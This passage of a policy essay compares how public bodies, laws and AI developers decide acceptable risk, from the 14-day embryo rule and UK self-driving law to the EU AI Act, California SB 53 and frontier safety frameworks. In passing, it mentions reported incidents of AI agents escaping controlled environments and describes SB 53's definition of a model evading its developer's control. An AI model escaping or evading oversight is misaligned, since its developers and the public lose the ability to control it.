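The limit did not produce moral agreement, since someone who believes that embryo research is killing will object to it even on the second day. But because of the limit, both sides knew what would happen, and it has now lasted 36 years. It probably helped that scientists gave up very little, since for about the first 25 years nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days. Like HSE's upper limits for industrial risk, the rule was easier to accept because it seldom stopped people from doing what they wanted.

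Scientists can now culture human embryos beyond 14 days, PoliticsHome reports. In 2024, the HFEA recommended raising the legal limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Scientists know little about development in the third and fourth weeks, and supporters hope that studying it will teach them more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days.

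The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, began a review of the limit in 2025. Its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced that more than 100 people would meet to discuss the options. The council planned to publish its full findings in summer 2026, according to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs*. Its director, Danielle Hamm, has suggested the basic ethical considerations may be "largely unchanged" since 1990, but advances in science and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them.

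Opponents of embryo research may have accepted the 14-day limit as a permanent compromise. If so, they could reasonably complain that the limit is being changed as soon as scientists reach it. Supporters can reply that Parliament never promised to keep it forever, and that the benefits of research beyond 14 days were once only hypothetical. Parliament would have to pass a new law to change the limit, so nobody can do it by quietly approving one longer experiment.

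### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, and people disagree about how often is acceptable. One person might allow the cars on the road as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Another might require them to be ten times safer, because passengers cannot correct the cars' mistakes or because companies profit from the cars.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles between 2018 and 2022. They considered several answers to "how safe is safe enough?", such as matching a competent and careful driver or being much safer than the average one. They treated the choice as a political one for ministers, with expert advice. They therefore recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a safety standard that includes a comparison with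 the harm human drivers cause.

Parliament went a little further in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and set part of the standard itself. The Act works like this:

1. The Secretary of State prepares a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.
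2. The Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle can drive itself legally and to an "acceptably safe standard", with particular regard to the principles.
3. If the vehicle passes, the Secretary of State can authorise it for use on the road.

The two aims in the first step differ. Suppose careful and competent drivers would cause two deaths per billion miles, while all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, cause five. A self-driving car that caused three would probably make the roads safer if it replaced typical drivers, but it would be less safe than a careful and competent driver. So Parliament chose to exclude some vehicles that would save lives. It may have had good reasons, such as keeping public trust, but this is a value judgment that vehicle testing could not have settled.

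The "careful and competent" standard also has no numerical threshold. It is the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. A court can apply it to a driver who ran a red light, but it is less clear how to apply it to a car that never gets tired and sometimes mistakes a plastic bag for a child. The Secretary of State still has to interpret the benchmark and decide what evidence is enough.

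The UK government opened a consultation on its draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026) and closed it on 9 September. There are ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and they cover control of the vehicle, response to hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adaptation to road conditions. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), and expects the full system to be in place by late that year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

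### What happens when nobody wins the argument?

Every procedure needs a rule for what happens if the participants can't agree. This default can matter more than the rest of the procedure, especially when people disagree about ends, because they are then likely to deadlock.

Suppose ten councillors vote on whether a chlorine tank may stay beside a town, and they split five to five. The tank has to go if the permit expires unless the council renews it, but it stays if the permit continues until the council withdraws it. The councillors' views and votes are the same in both cases, so whoever wrote the permit rule decided the result, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about chlorine.

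The European votes on genetically modified crops worked this way. If the law had required a qualified majority in favour before any crop could go on sale, the same votes would have amounted to a ban. Under the actual rule they led to authorisation, and each government could tell its voters that it had not supported the crop. Only the Commission had to defend the view that the remaining risk was acceptable, and it could point to EFSA and to its legal duty to decide.

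A default may be the best way available to settle a dispute if people agree on it in advance and understand which outcome it favours. A default also protects the British limit on embryo research, since research beyond 14 days remains illegal if Parliament cannot agree on a new limit. But Parliament openly debated embryo research before it adopted that rule, while few Europeans would have guessed from the voting rules that deadlock favoured new crops.

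The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who set the level | What happens without further agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American impact statements | The agency, for each project, within the limits of other laws | The agency may proceed after its study, unless a court stops it |
| EU genetically modified crops | The Commission, on EFSA's advice; since 2015, also each member state for cultivation | The Commission decides, and in practice authorises |
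| British embryo research | Parliament, at 14 days | Longer research remains illegal |
| British self-driving vehicles | Parliament in general terms, and the Secretary of State in detail | A vehicle without authorisation may not drive itself |

Only the embryo rule, a limit set by a public body, clearly held, in that people on both sides lived with it for decades. NEPA has lasted even longer, but supporters and opponents of projects have kept using it to fight each other, and the firmest protection came from laws that set their own limits. The European procedure produced decisions that were not widely accepted, and the EU has since removed part of the dispute from that procedure. The British system for self-driving vehicles is too new to judge.

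This is weak evidence that a procedure works better on a contested goal when a public body has also set a limit. Any procedure that ends in a decision must have either someone who decides or a default, so finding one or the other is unsurprising. The more interesting claim, that an openly chosen limit lasts better than a hidden default, rests mostly on one case.

The embryo limit also had other advantages. It barely restricted scientists' work for its first 25 years, and a single national parliament could adopt it without the consent of 27 governments. The cases are also famous partly because people fought over them, and a procedure that quietly settled a dispute about ends without a fixed line would be much less likely to attract attention.

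Drawing a line does not always settle a dispute either. In 1973, the US Supreme Court drew one for abortion, based on the three trimesters of pregnancy. The Court replaced that scheme in 1992 and withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Americans argued about abortion throughout.

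## Whom do AI laws leave to decide how much risk is acceptable?

In the disputes over deer, maize, embryos and self-driving cars, a public body had the final say, though sometimes only by default. AI laws mostly leave the first decision on acceptable risk to the company that builds the system. They differ mainly in whether a public authority can overrule the company afterwards, and on what grounds.

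### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright, including some kinds of social scoring, so legislators set the acceptable level of risk for those uses themselves. The act lets companies sell AI systems for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, if the systems meet certain requirements.

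Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applicants. The Act calls this company the provider and requires it to manage the program's risks throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text of the duty, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks of normal use and of foreseeable misuse.
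3. It takes account of anything it learns from monitoring the program after sale.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks.
5. It tests the program before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

The measures must be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this or by what standard.

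Suppose the tests show that the program wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified applicants under 50 and 8 percent of older ones. The engineers retrain it, and the rate for older applicants falls to 6 percent. If 100,000 qualified older people apply, the program will wrongly reject 6,000 of them, 1,000 more than it would among the same number of younger applicants. In practice, the provider will usually judge whether that gap is acceptable. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) explains that most providers of high-risk systems assess for themselves whether they comply with the Act.

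The duty to define thresholds beforehand stops the provider from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. But the Act requires only that the thresholds be appropriate to the program's purpose, so the provider could have chosen a gap of half a percentage point or of five points.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it leaves out any risk that nobody knows how to reduce, even though such a risk might be the best reason not to sell the program.

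The provider must reduce covered risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Suppose engineers could close the remaining gap for €5 million, and the program earns €1 million a year. Read alone, this phrase would require the provider to spend the money, because the work is feasible. Another paragraph mentions an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, so a court might let the provider consider cost, though no court has had to decide this yet.

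*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while legislators were still negotiating, called the Commission's original approach unworkable. It recommended amendments to bring reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations into the judgment of acceptability, along with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The final text is somewhat looser, covering "relevant" rather than "any" residual risks, but it still does not explicitly require the judgment to be reasonable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to fill this gap by interpreting "acceptable residual risk" in the light of precaution, proportionality and the British ALARP principle. Providers would then know when they may stop spending on risk reduction, but someone would still have to choose how far the cost must exceed the benefit, as HSE's inspectors do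 with their disproportion factor.

Public authorities can overrule the provider. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Under Article 82, they must require action if they find that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. A provider that violates its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

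None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

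### What harmonised standards can settle

The Commission has asked European standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems. A provider that follows such a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standards, although they remain voluntary.

A standard can specify how many applications to test the program on, how to record the results, and when to repeat the tests. It could also specify how large a gap between older and younger applicants is acceptable, but standards on risk management often leave that out. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. If the AI standards take the same approach, the provider will know how to document its criterion but will still have to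 choose it.

Even choosing a metric can involve a dispute about values. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two towns, and 500 from the first and 300 from the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate program would shortlist 50 percent of the applicants from the first town and 30 percent from the second. A program that shortlisted 40 percent from each would reject at least 100 qualified people from the first town. The accurate program treats equally qualified people alike, while the other gives both towns the same success rate. People can reasonably call either program fair, so requiring one metric in a standard means choosing between two views of fairness.

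Orwat and colleagues doubt that standards bodies should take sides in this way. These bodies are private, companies can usually afford to send more experts to their meetings than charities can, and the people affected are often not represented. Courts also have little control over the standards these bodies write. But if a standard covers only procedure, Orwat and colleagues expect providers to concentrate on satisfying it and to reduce risks only as far as the level they have chosen for themselves.

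The company decides how much risk is acceptable unless a standard sets an acceptable level of risk, in which case the decision moves to a technical committee. If there is no suitable harmonised standard, the Act also allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", and a public institution would then be responsible for any level they contained.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

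The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this is a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

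The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) put the number of models above this line at about 25. The line determines who has to follow the rules but doesn't set how much risk they may impose. It may also miss some dangerous models, since one trained with less computation could still do great harm if used to run critical infrastructure.

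The duties listed in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* include testing the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents. Article 55 doesn't specify how far a risk must be reduced, so a developer that halved one could not tell from the text whether that was enough. Carey argues that the vagueness leaves the definition of systemic risk largely to the developers, who know most about the models and who helped to shape the more detailed rules. Carey borrows a complaint from Luhmann, the sociologist on whom Teubner drew, that some legal formulas leave every decision open and only give the impression that something is happening.

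Those more detailed rules are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Under the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company that signs agrees to do roughly the following:

1. It writes a safety framework, a document that explains how it will assess severe risks and decide whether they are acceptable.
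2. For each systemic risk it normally defines a series of tiers, based on what a model is able to do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. It estimates the probability and the severity of each harm.
4. It compares the model with its tiers and leaves a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or people find a way around the safeguards.
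5. It goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and assesses the risks again.
6. It sends the AI Office, a part of the Commission, a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The tiers are capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do and serve as a proxy for the risk itself. The estimates in the third step can be numbers or words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A company can therefore follow the procedure without ever stating how likely a disaster is allowed to be.

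Suppose two developers test their models on the same 100 simulated computer networks. One decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can break into at least 50 of them. The other sets the line at 90. A model that breaks into 70 would then need extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could be following the Code, provided that each can justify its line.

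The Code's main check on developers' freedom to set their own risk tiers is that each must explain how its tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable. This check is weaker than it looks because the Code defines "acceptable" only by the developer's own criteria. The AI Office could reject the second developer's reasoning if it rested on a factual mistake, such as the belief that real networks are much harder to break into than simulated ones. If the facts were right, the AI Office would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable in order to reject the reasoning.

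Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that the Code lets providers set their own acceptable level of risk, but does not let them adjust it flexibly just before deciding whether to release a model. This restriction matters because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be tempted to judge its risks acceptable. The protection is partial, since a company may confirm its framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on sale, and may change it later if it records what it changed and why.

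A company may also choose to give outsiders a say in its decision to proceed. A signatory must describe whether governments or other external actors influence that decision, and by what process, but it could truthfully answer that none do.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will shift companies towards safer practices, and it may well do so. Most of the leading Western developers signed it in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

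### When the Commission disagrees

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can now ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Developers that ignore these requests can be fined on the same scale as providers of high-risk systems.

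Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore accept that the second developer in the example had followed every step and still tell it to add safeguards. No American state has a similar power to overrule a company. But the Act doesn't give the Commission an acceptable level of risk to apply either. If the Commission intervened, it would set a level for one model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court.

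In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, the lawyer Stijn Huijts argued on the Platform Law Blog that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market, which would leave a gap in this power. The Code does ask signatories to consider risk during development. But if a company never sells a model, it may still decide alone how much risk to take with it.

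### American state laws

California was the first American state to pass a law on severe risks from frontier models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain actions by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

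The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set a threshold for how severe the harm must be, with no numerical probability attached. "Material" suggests that the risk must be more than trivial, but the law does not specify whether this means a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The definition determines which disasters a developer must plan for, but does not forbid the developer to release a model that might cause one.

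The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it reviews them before release. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about its catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover.

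SB 53 makes companies' promises enforceable, as the European rule on codes of conduct does, and so may encourage them to promise less. Suppose a developer promises never to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, then releases one that it puts at 1 in 1,000. That developer has broken the law. A rival that promises only that its senior managers will weigh the risks and benefits could release an equally dangerous model and probably comply, as long as the managers held that discussion and its framework covered the required subjects. Publication puts some pressure on companies to promise more, since journalists and customers can compare their frameworks.

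The duties in California and Europe are similar enough that METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted a template for a single framework and marked which parts came from the Code and which from SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have forbidden a developer to release a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version drops that ban and largely follows California's law. Developers must publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

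California had made a similar choice. In 2024, its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but judges would have made the final decision and could have developed its meaning case by case, as British judges did with "reasonably practicable". Companies objected that they could not know in advance what a court would decide. Without the ban, they know much better what the law requires of them, because they write the limit themselves.

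Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company did what it said, which is valuable where the only evidence would otherwise be the company's word. The standard an auditor may use determines whether the auditor can also say that the company's chosen level of risk is too high.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private organisations chosen by the attorney general certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The acceptable level of risk would then depend largely on the certifier, so developers could be tempted to look for a lenient one. AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their independence. This would make auditors more trustworthy, but the bill does not specify how much risk they should accept.

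At the national level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so the title of the Associated Press's article, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), is fair.

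The main instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Procedure required | Who sets the acceptable level | Who can override it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Identify, estimate, reduce and test the risks of a high-risk system | The provider, perhaps guided by a standard | National market surveillance authorities | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents | Not stated; in practice the developer | The Commission | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 |
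| EU Code of Practice | Justify acceptance criteria in advance and proceed only if they are met | The developer | The Commission, through its powers under the Act | No; one way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | The developer | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties for violations | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | The developer | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties for violations | Yes, from January 2027 |
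| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | The company | Nobody | No |

### The case against leaving the choice to companies

Orwat and colleagues make the fullest case against this arrangement, at least for the European law. They focus mainly on fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, rather than on disasters. They argue that regulators of environmental or workplace safety can use knowledge of how much illness a given amount of a chemical causes. Research on AI can show why a program rejects more older applicants, but not how many wrongful rejections a society should accept.

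When two rights conflict, a legislature or a court normally decides between them. A court asks whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether a less harmful option would do, and whether the restriction is proportionate. The provider of the recruitment program must make much the same judgment under Article 9, but it will weigh the applicants' rights against its own profits. It is also unlikely to conclude that employers should go back to reading the applications themselves.

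The provider may also pass some of the risk to others. Article 9 requires it to give the employer using the program information that includes the remaining risks. The employer may not understand what a 6 percent error rate means for older applicants, and the applicants may never hear about it. Orwat and colleagues conclude that the major choices should be made through democratic processes that include the people affected.

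One possible reply is that elected legislators did make the major choices. They decided which uses to ban, regulate or leave alone, and openly delegated the rest. No parliament could set an error rate for every recruitment program and medical scanner. Governments routinely delegate such details. Britain, for example, leaves most decisions on industrial risk to standards of good practice that no elected person has voted on.

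This is a good reply to the charge that any delegation is undemocratic, but it is less convincing about this one. HSE agrees good practice with unions, employers and government departments, and it has to answer for the result. A company that sells recruitment software answers mainly to its owners, and the job applicants are not its customers. If Parliament had let each laboratory decide how long to keep embryos alive, few people would have accepted the arrangement just because Parliament had voted for it.

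Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), raises a problem that would remain even if the right people set the acceptable level of risk. She argues that treating a technology's harms as risks already takes a position on the technology, because risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt it and tries to fix it. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and it can make policy decisions look like technical ones. It also seldom compensates the people who are hurt. Lawsuits, by contrast, let injured people complain, and companies can learn from the results which precautions they neglected.

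Article 9 fits this description fairly well, since it concerns risks that the provider can reduce by design. A smaller gap in error rates does not address the concern of an applicant who thinks that no machine should judge her. She objects to the goal, as the townspeople objected to the explosives plant, and a risk assessment has no obvious place to record that objection. The Act's outright bans are the exception, because there legislators considered whether some uses should exist at all and decided that they should not.

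Kaminski also distinguishes four forms of risk regulation: the heavily quantitative assessments of American agencies, the public oversight of NEPA, the British practice of directing inspectors to the greatest risks, and the management systems that companies use for their own risks. SB 53's publication requirements come from something like the NEPA model, and much of the rest comes from company management. But under NEPA, a federal agency usually studies a project that someone else wants to build, and opponents can sue the agency. Under SB 53, the developer studies its own product, and only the attorney general can seek penalties if the study falls short.

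### The case for starting with principles

Other researchers see broad duties as a reasonable starting point. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and less expensive for regulators to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas principles adapt better.

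They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice depends on several assumptions, which they list:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve them.
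- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with the uncertainty.

If these assumptions are wrong, they accept that governments might do better to start with more rules. They call for close supervision because of their assumption about incentives, so their argument does not support giving companies a principle and leaving them unsupervised.

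An early rule can fix a method before anyone knows enough about it, as an example in Carey shows. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to let small fish escape, which scientists thought would protect the stock. Later research suggested that catching the largest fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. If a law in 2024 had prescribed one way to test AI models, it could easily have had the same problem.

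But the new research discredited only the mesh, not any target for how many fish should remain in the sea. A level can outlast the methods used to meet it. HSE's limits for individual risk have outlasted several generations of industrial equipment, and the limit on embryo research outlasted the techniques of the 1980s. A level can also become outdated, for example when a cheap new safeguard makes an old risk unnecessary, but advances in engineering do not usually have that effect.

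The case for waiting is therefore strong for test protocols and safeguards, where more knowledge will eventually show what works. It is much weaker for the acceptable level of risk, because that dispute is mostly about what Klinke and Renn call ambiguity, which more research seldom settles, rather than uncertainty, which waiting helps with.

The assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices is only partly true. A regulator can tell that a developer tested its model too briefly, even without a rule on testing. But if the developer tested the model well and then accepted a high risk, the regulator has no agreed level of risk to judge that decision by.

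Even so, delegation could help a government prepare to set a level later. Each signatory to the Code must send the AI Office its criteria and its reasons. After a few years, the AI Office will be able to see which developers set their line at 50 simulated networks and which at 90, and ask the second group why. A common level could then emerge from individual cases, because companies might converge on a stricter line or the Commission might begin to reject the weakest justifications. Outsiders can make a similar but less detailed comparison using the frameworks published in California and New York.

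An interim arrangement also needs someone who is expected to end it. The Commission has the information and can overrule a developer, but Article 55 does not require it to say what risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those definitions determine who has to comply, so the department can do this job without ever considering how much risk the developers may take.

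Until someone considers whether a risk is acceptable, the default determines the outcome, as it did for genetically modified crops. None of the instruments in the table requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before releasing a frontier model. If the AI Office is busy, or its staff cannot agree whether a risk is too high, the model stays on sale at the level of risk its developer chose. The default is the opposite for self-driving cars in Britain, which need the Secretary of State's authorisation before they can drive themselves on the roads.

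## How do AI developers set the level when it is left to them?

Developers had promised to set their own limits before any of these laws took effect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measured its models' risks and when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. The UK government announced that a company that could not keep its risks below that point would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

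How strict this is depends on who makes the judgment. Each company makes it for itself, according to a law firm's summary, Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies were to take input from their home governments "as appropriate", so those governments could comment but had no veto.

At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Meanwhile, the companies wrote their own thresholds. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's policy by the research organisation GovAI.

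### From a threat to a signature

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which come first among the shared elements in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the process for a model that might help with cyberattacks runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI decides which threats to track. The possible harm must be severe, which means that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy.
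2. It sets capability thresholds. A model counts as "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help.
3. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The automated tests have pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance, and experts may investigate further.
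4. Staff list the ways in which the harm could come about, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard has to work.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk.

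The judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable comes in the last two steps. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of harmful requests, and attackers make 10,000 of them:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Ten requests get through, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for judging whether ten is few enough.

Whoever set the threshold also accepted some risk much earlier, when setting it. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind states that it will deem a model acceptable if the model has reached none of the framework's capability levels. The people who set those levels therefore accept all the risk below them. Defining severe harm has a similar effect. An attack that killed 500 people would fall below OpenAI's definition, even though it would be ten times as deadly as California's figure of 50. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

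Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found further gaps in Anthropic's first policy. Several models might each fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in combination. Anthropic had not rigorously justified its numerical thresholds, and the policy did not make clear who would be accountable if the company classified a dangerous model as safe.

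### Three standards compared

OpenAI dates its framework April 2025 and is revising it. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its own in April 2026. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the result of a larger rewrite earlier that year. They differ as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | The company explains whether the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safeguards must bring the risk to "an acceptable level" |
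| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | "The appropriate governance function" |
| **Who can object** | Staff can report violations; outside reviewers comment on some reports | Staff can raise concerns; the board can reverse a decision | Internal reviewers, through unspecified escalation procedures |
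| **What a rival's conduct changes** | Some promises to delay apply only if rivals are far behind or all have strong safety measures | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model | Rivals' models and safeguards count in judging misuse risk and security |

None of the three companies ties its standard to a numerical probability. "Sufficiently minimize" and "an acceptable level" both leave open how small the risk must be. Google DeepMind's wording is also circular at one point, because it will consider its safeguards adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", without saying what level is acceptable. The company accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

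The standards also differ in what they allow a company to consider. Suppose a model has a small chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe but might also speed up cancer research. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capabilities, the possible harm, the safeguards, and the risk from other companies' models. Cancer research is not on that list, though nothing prevents the chief executive from considering it. Anthropic includes the benefits in its main question. It promises to explain whether they justify the risk, but does not strictly require that they do before it goes ahead.

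Google DeepMind also weighs safety against "innovation", and explains its reasoning in one case. It recommends only moderately strong protection against the theft of a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks. State hackers might want such a model, but the company thinks that automated defences could limit the damage, and that stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much. This is a judgment about acceptable risk, and readers might disagree with it because the company would pay for the stronger protection, while other people would suffer most of the attacks.

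Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often do not fit established risk management. The three frameworks, for example, only partly follow the usual order of setting criteria before analysis. The companies choose capability thresholds in advance, but mostly decide how much remaining risk is acceptable once they have a model they want to release.

Nearly all the people who decide are company insiders. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may act without the group. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, normally hear of a decision after the executives have made it. Both must approve a decision in advance if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. Google DeepMind does not name the people who decide.

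Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can complain if they think the company has broken its policy. This complaint process is little help to an engineer who thinks the company followed its policy and still accepted far too much risk. People outside the companies, who would bear most of the harm, have no vote under any of the three frameworks.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic used to make a firmer commitment. In 2024 it confirmed that commitment, which was "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This required it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to stop if it could not.

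The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

What Anthropic recommends for developers can differ substantially from what it plans to do itself. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require much better security against theft. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of requests, and to help policymakers detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

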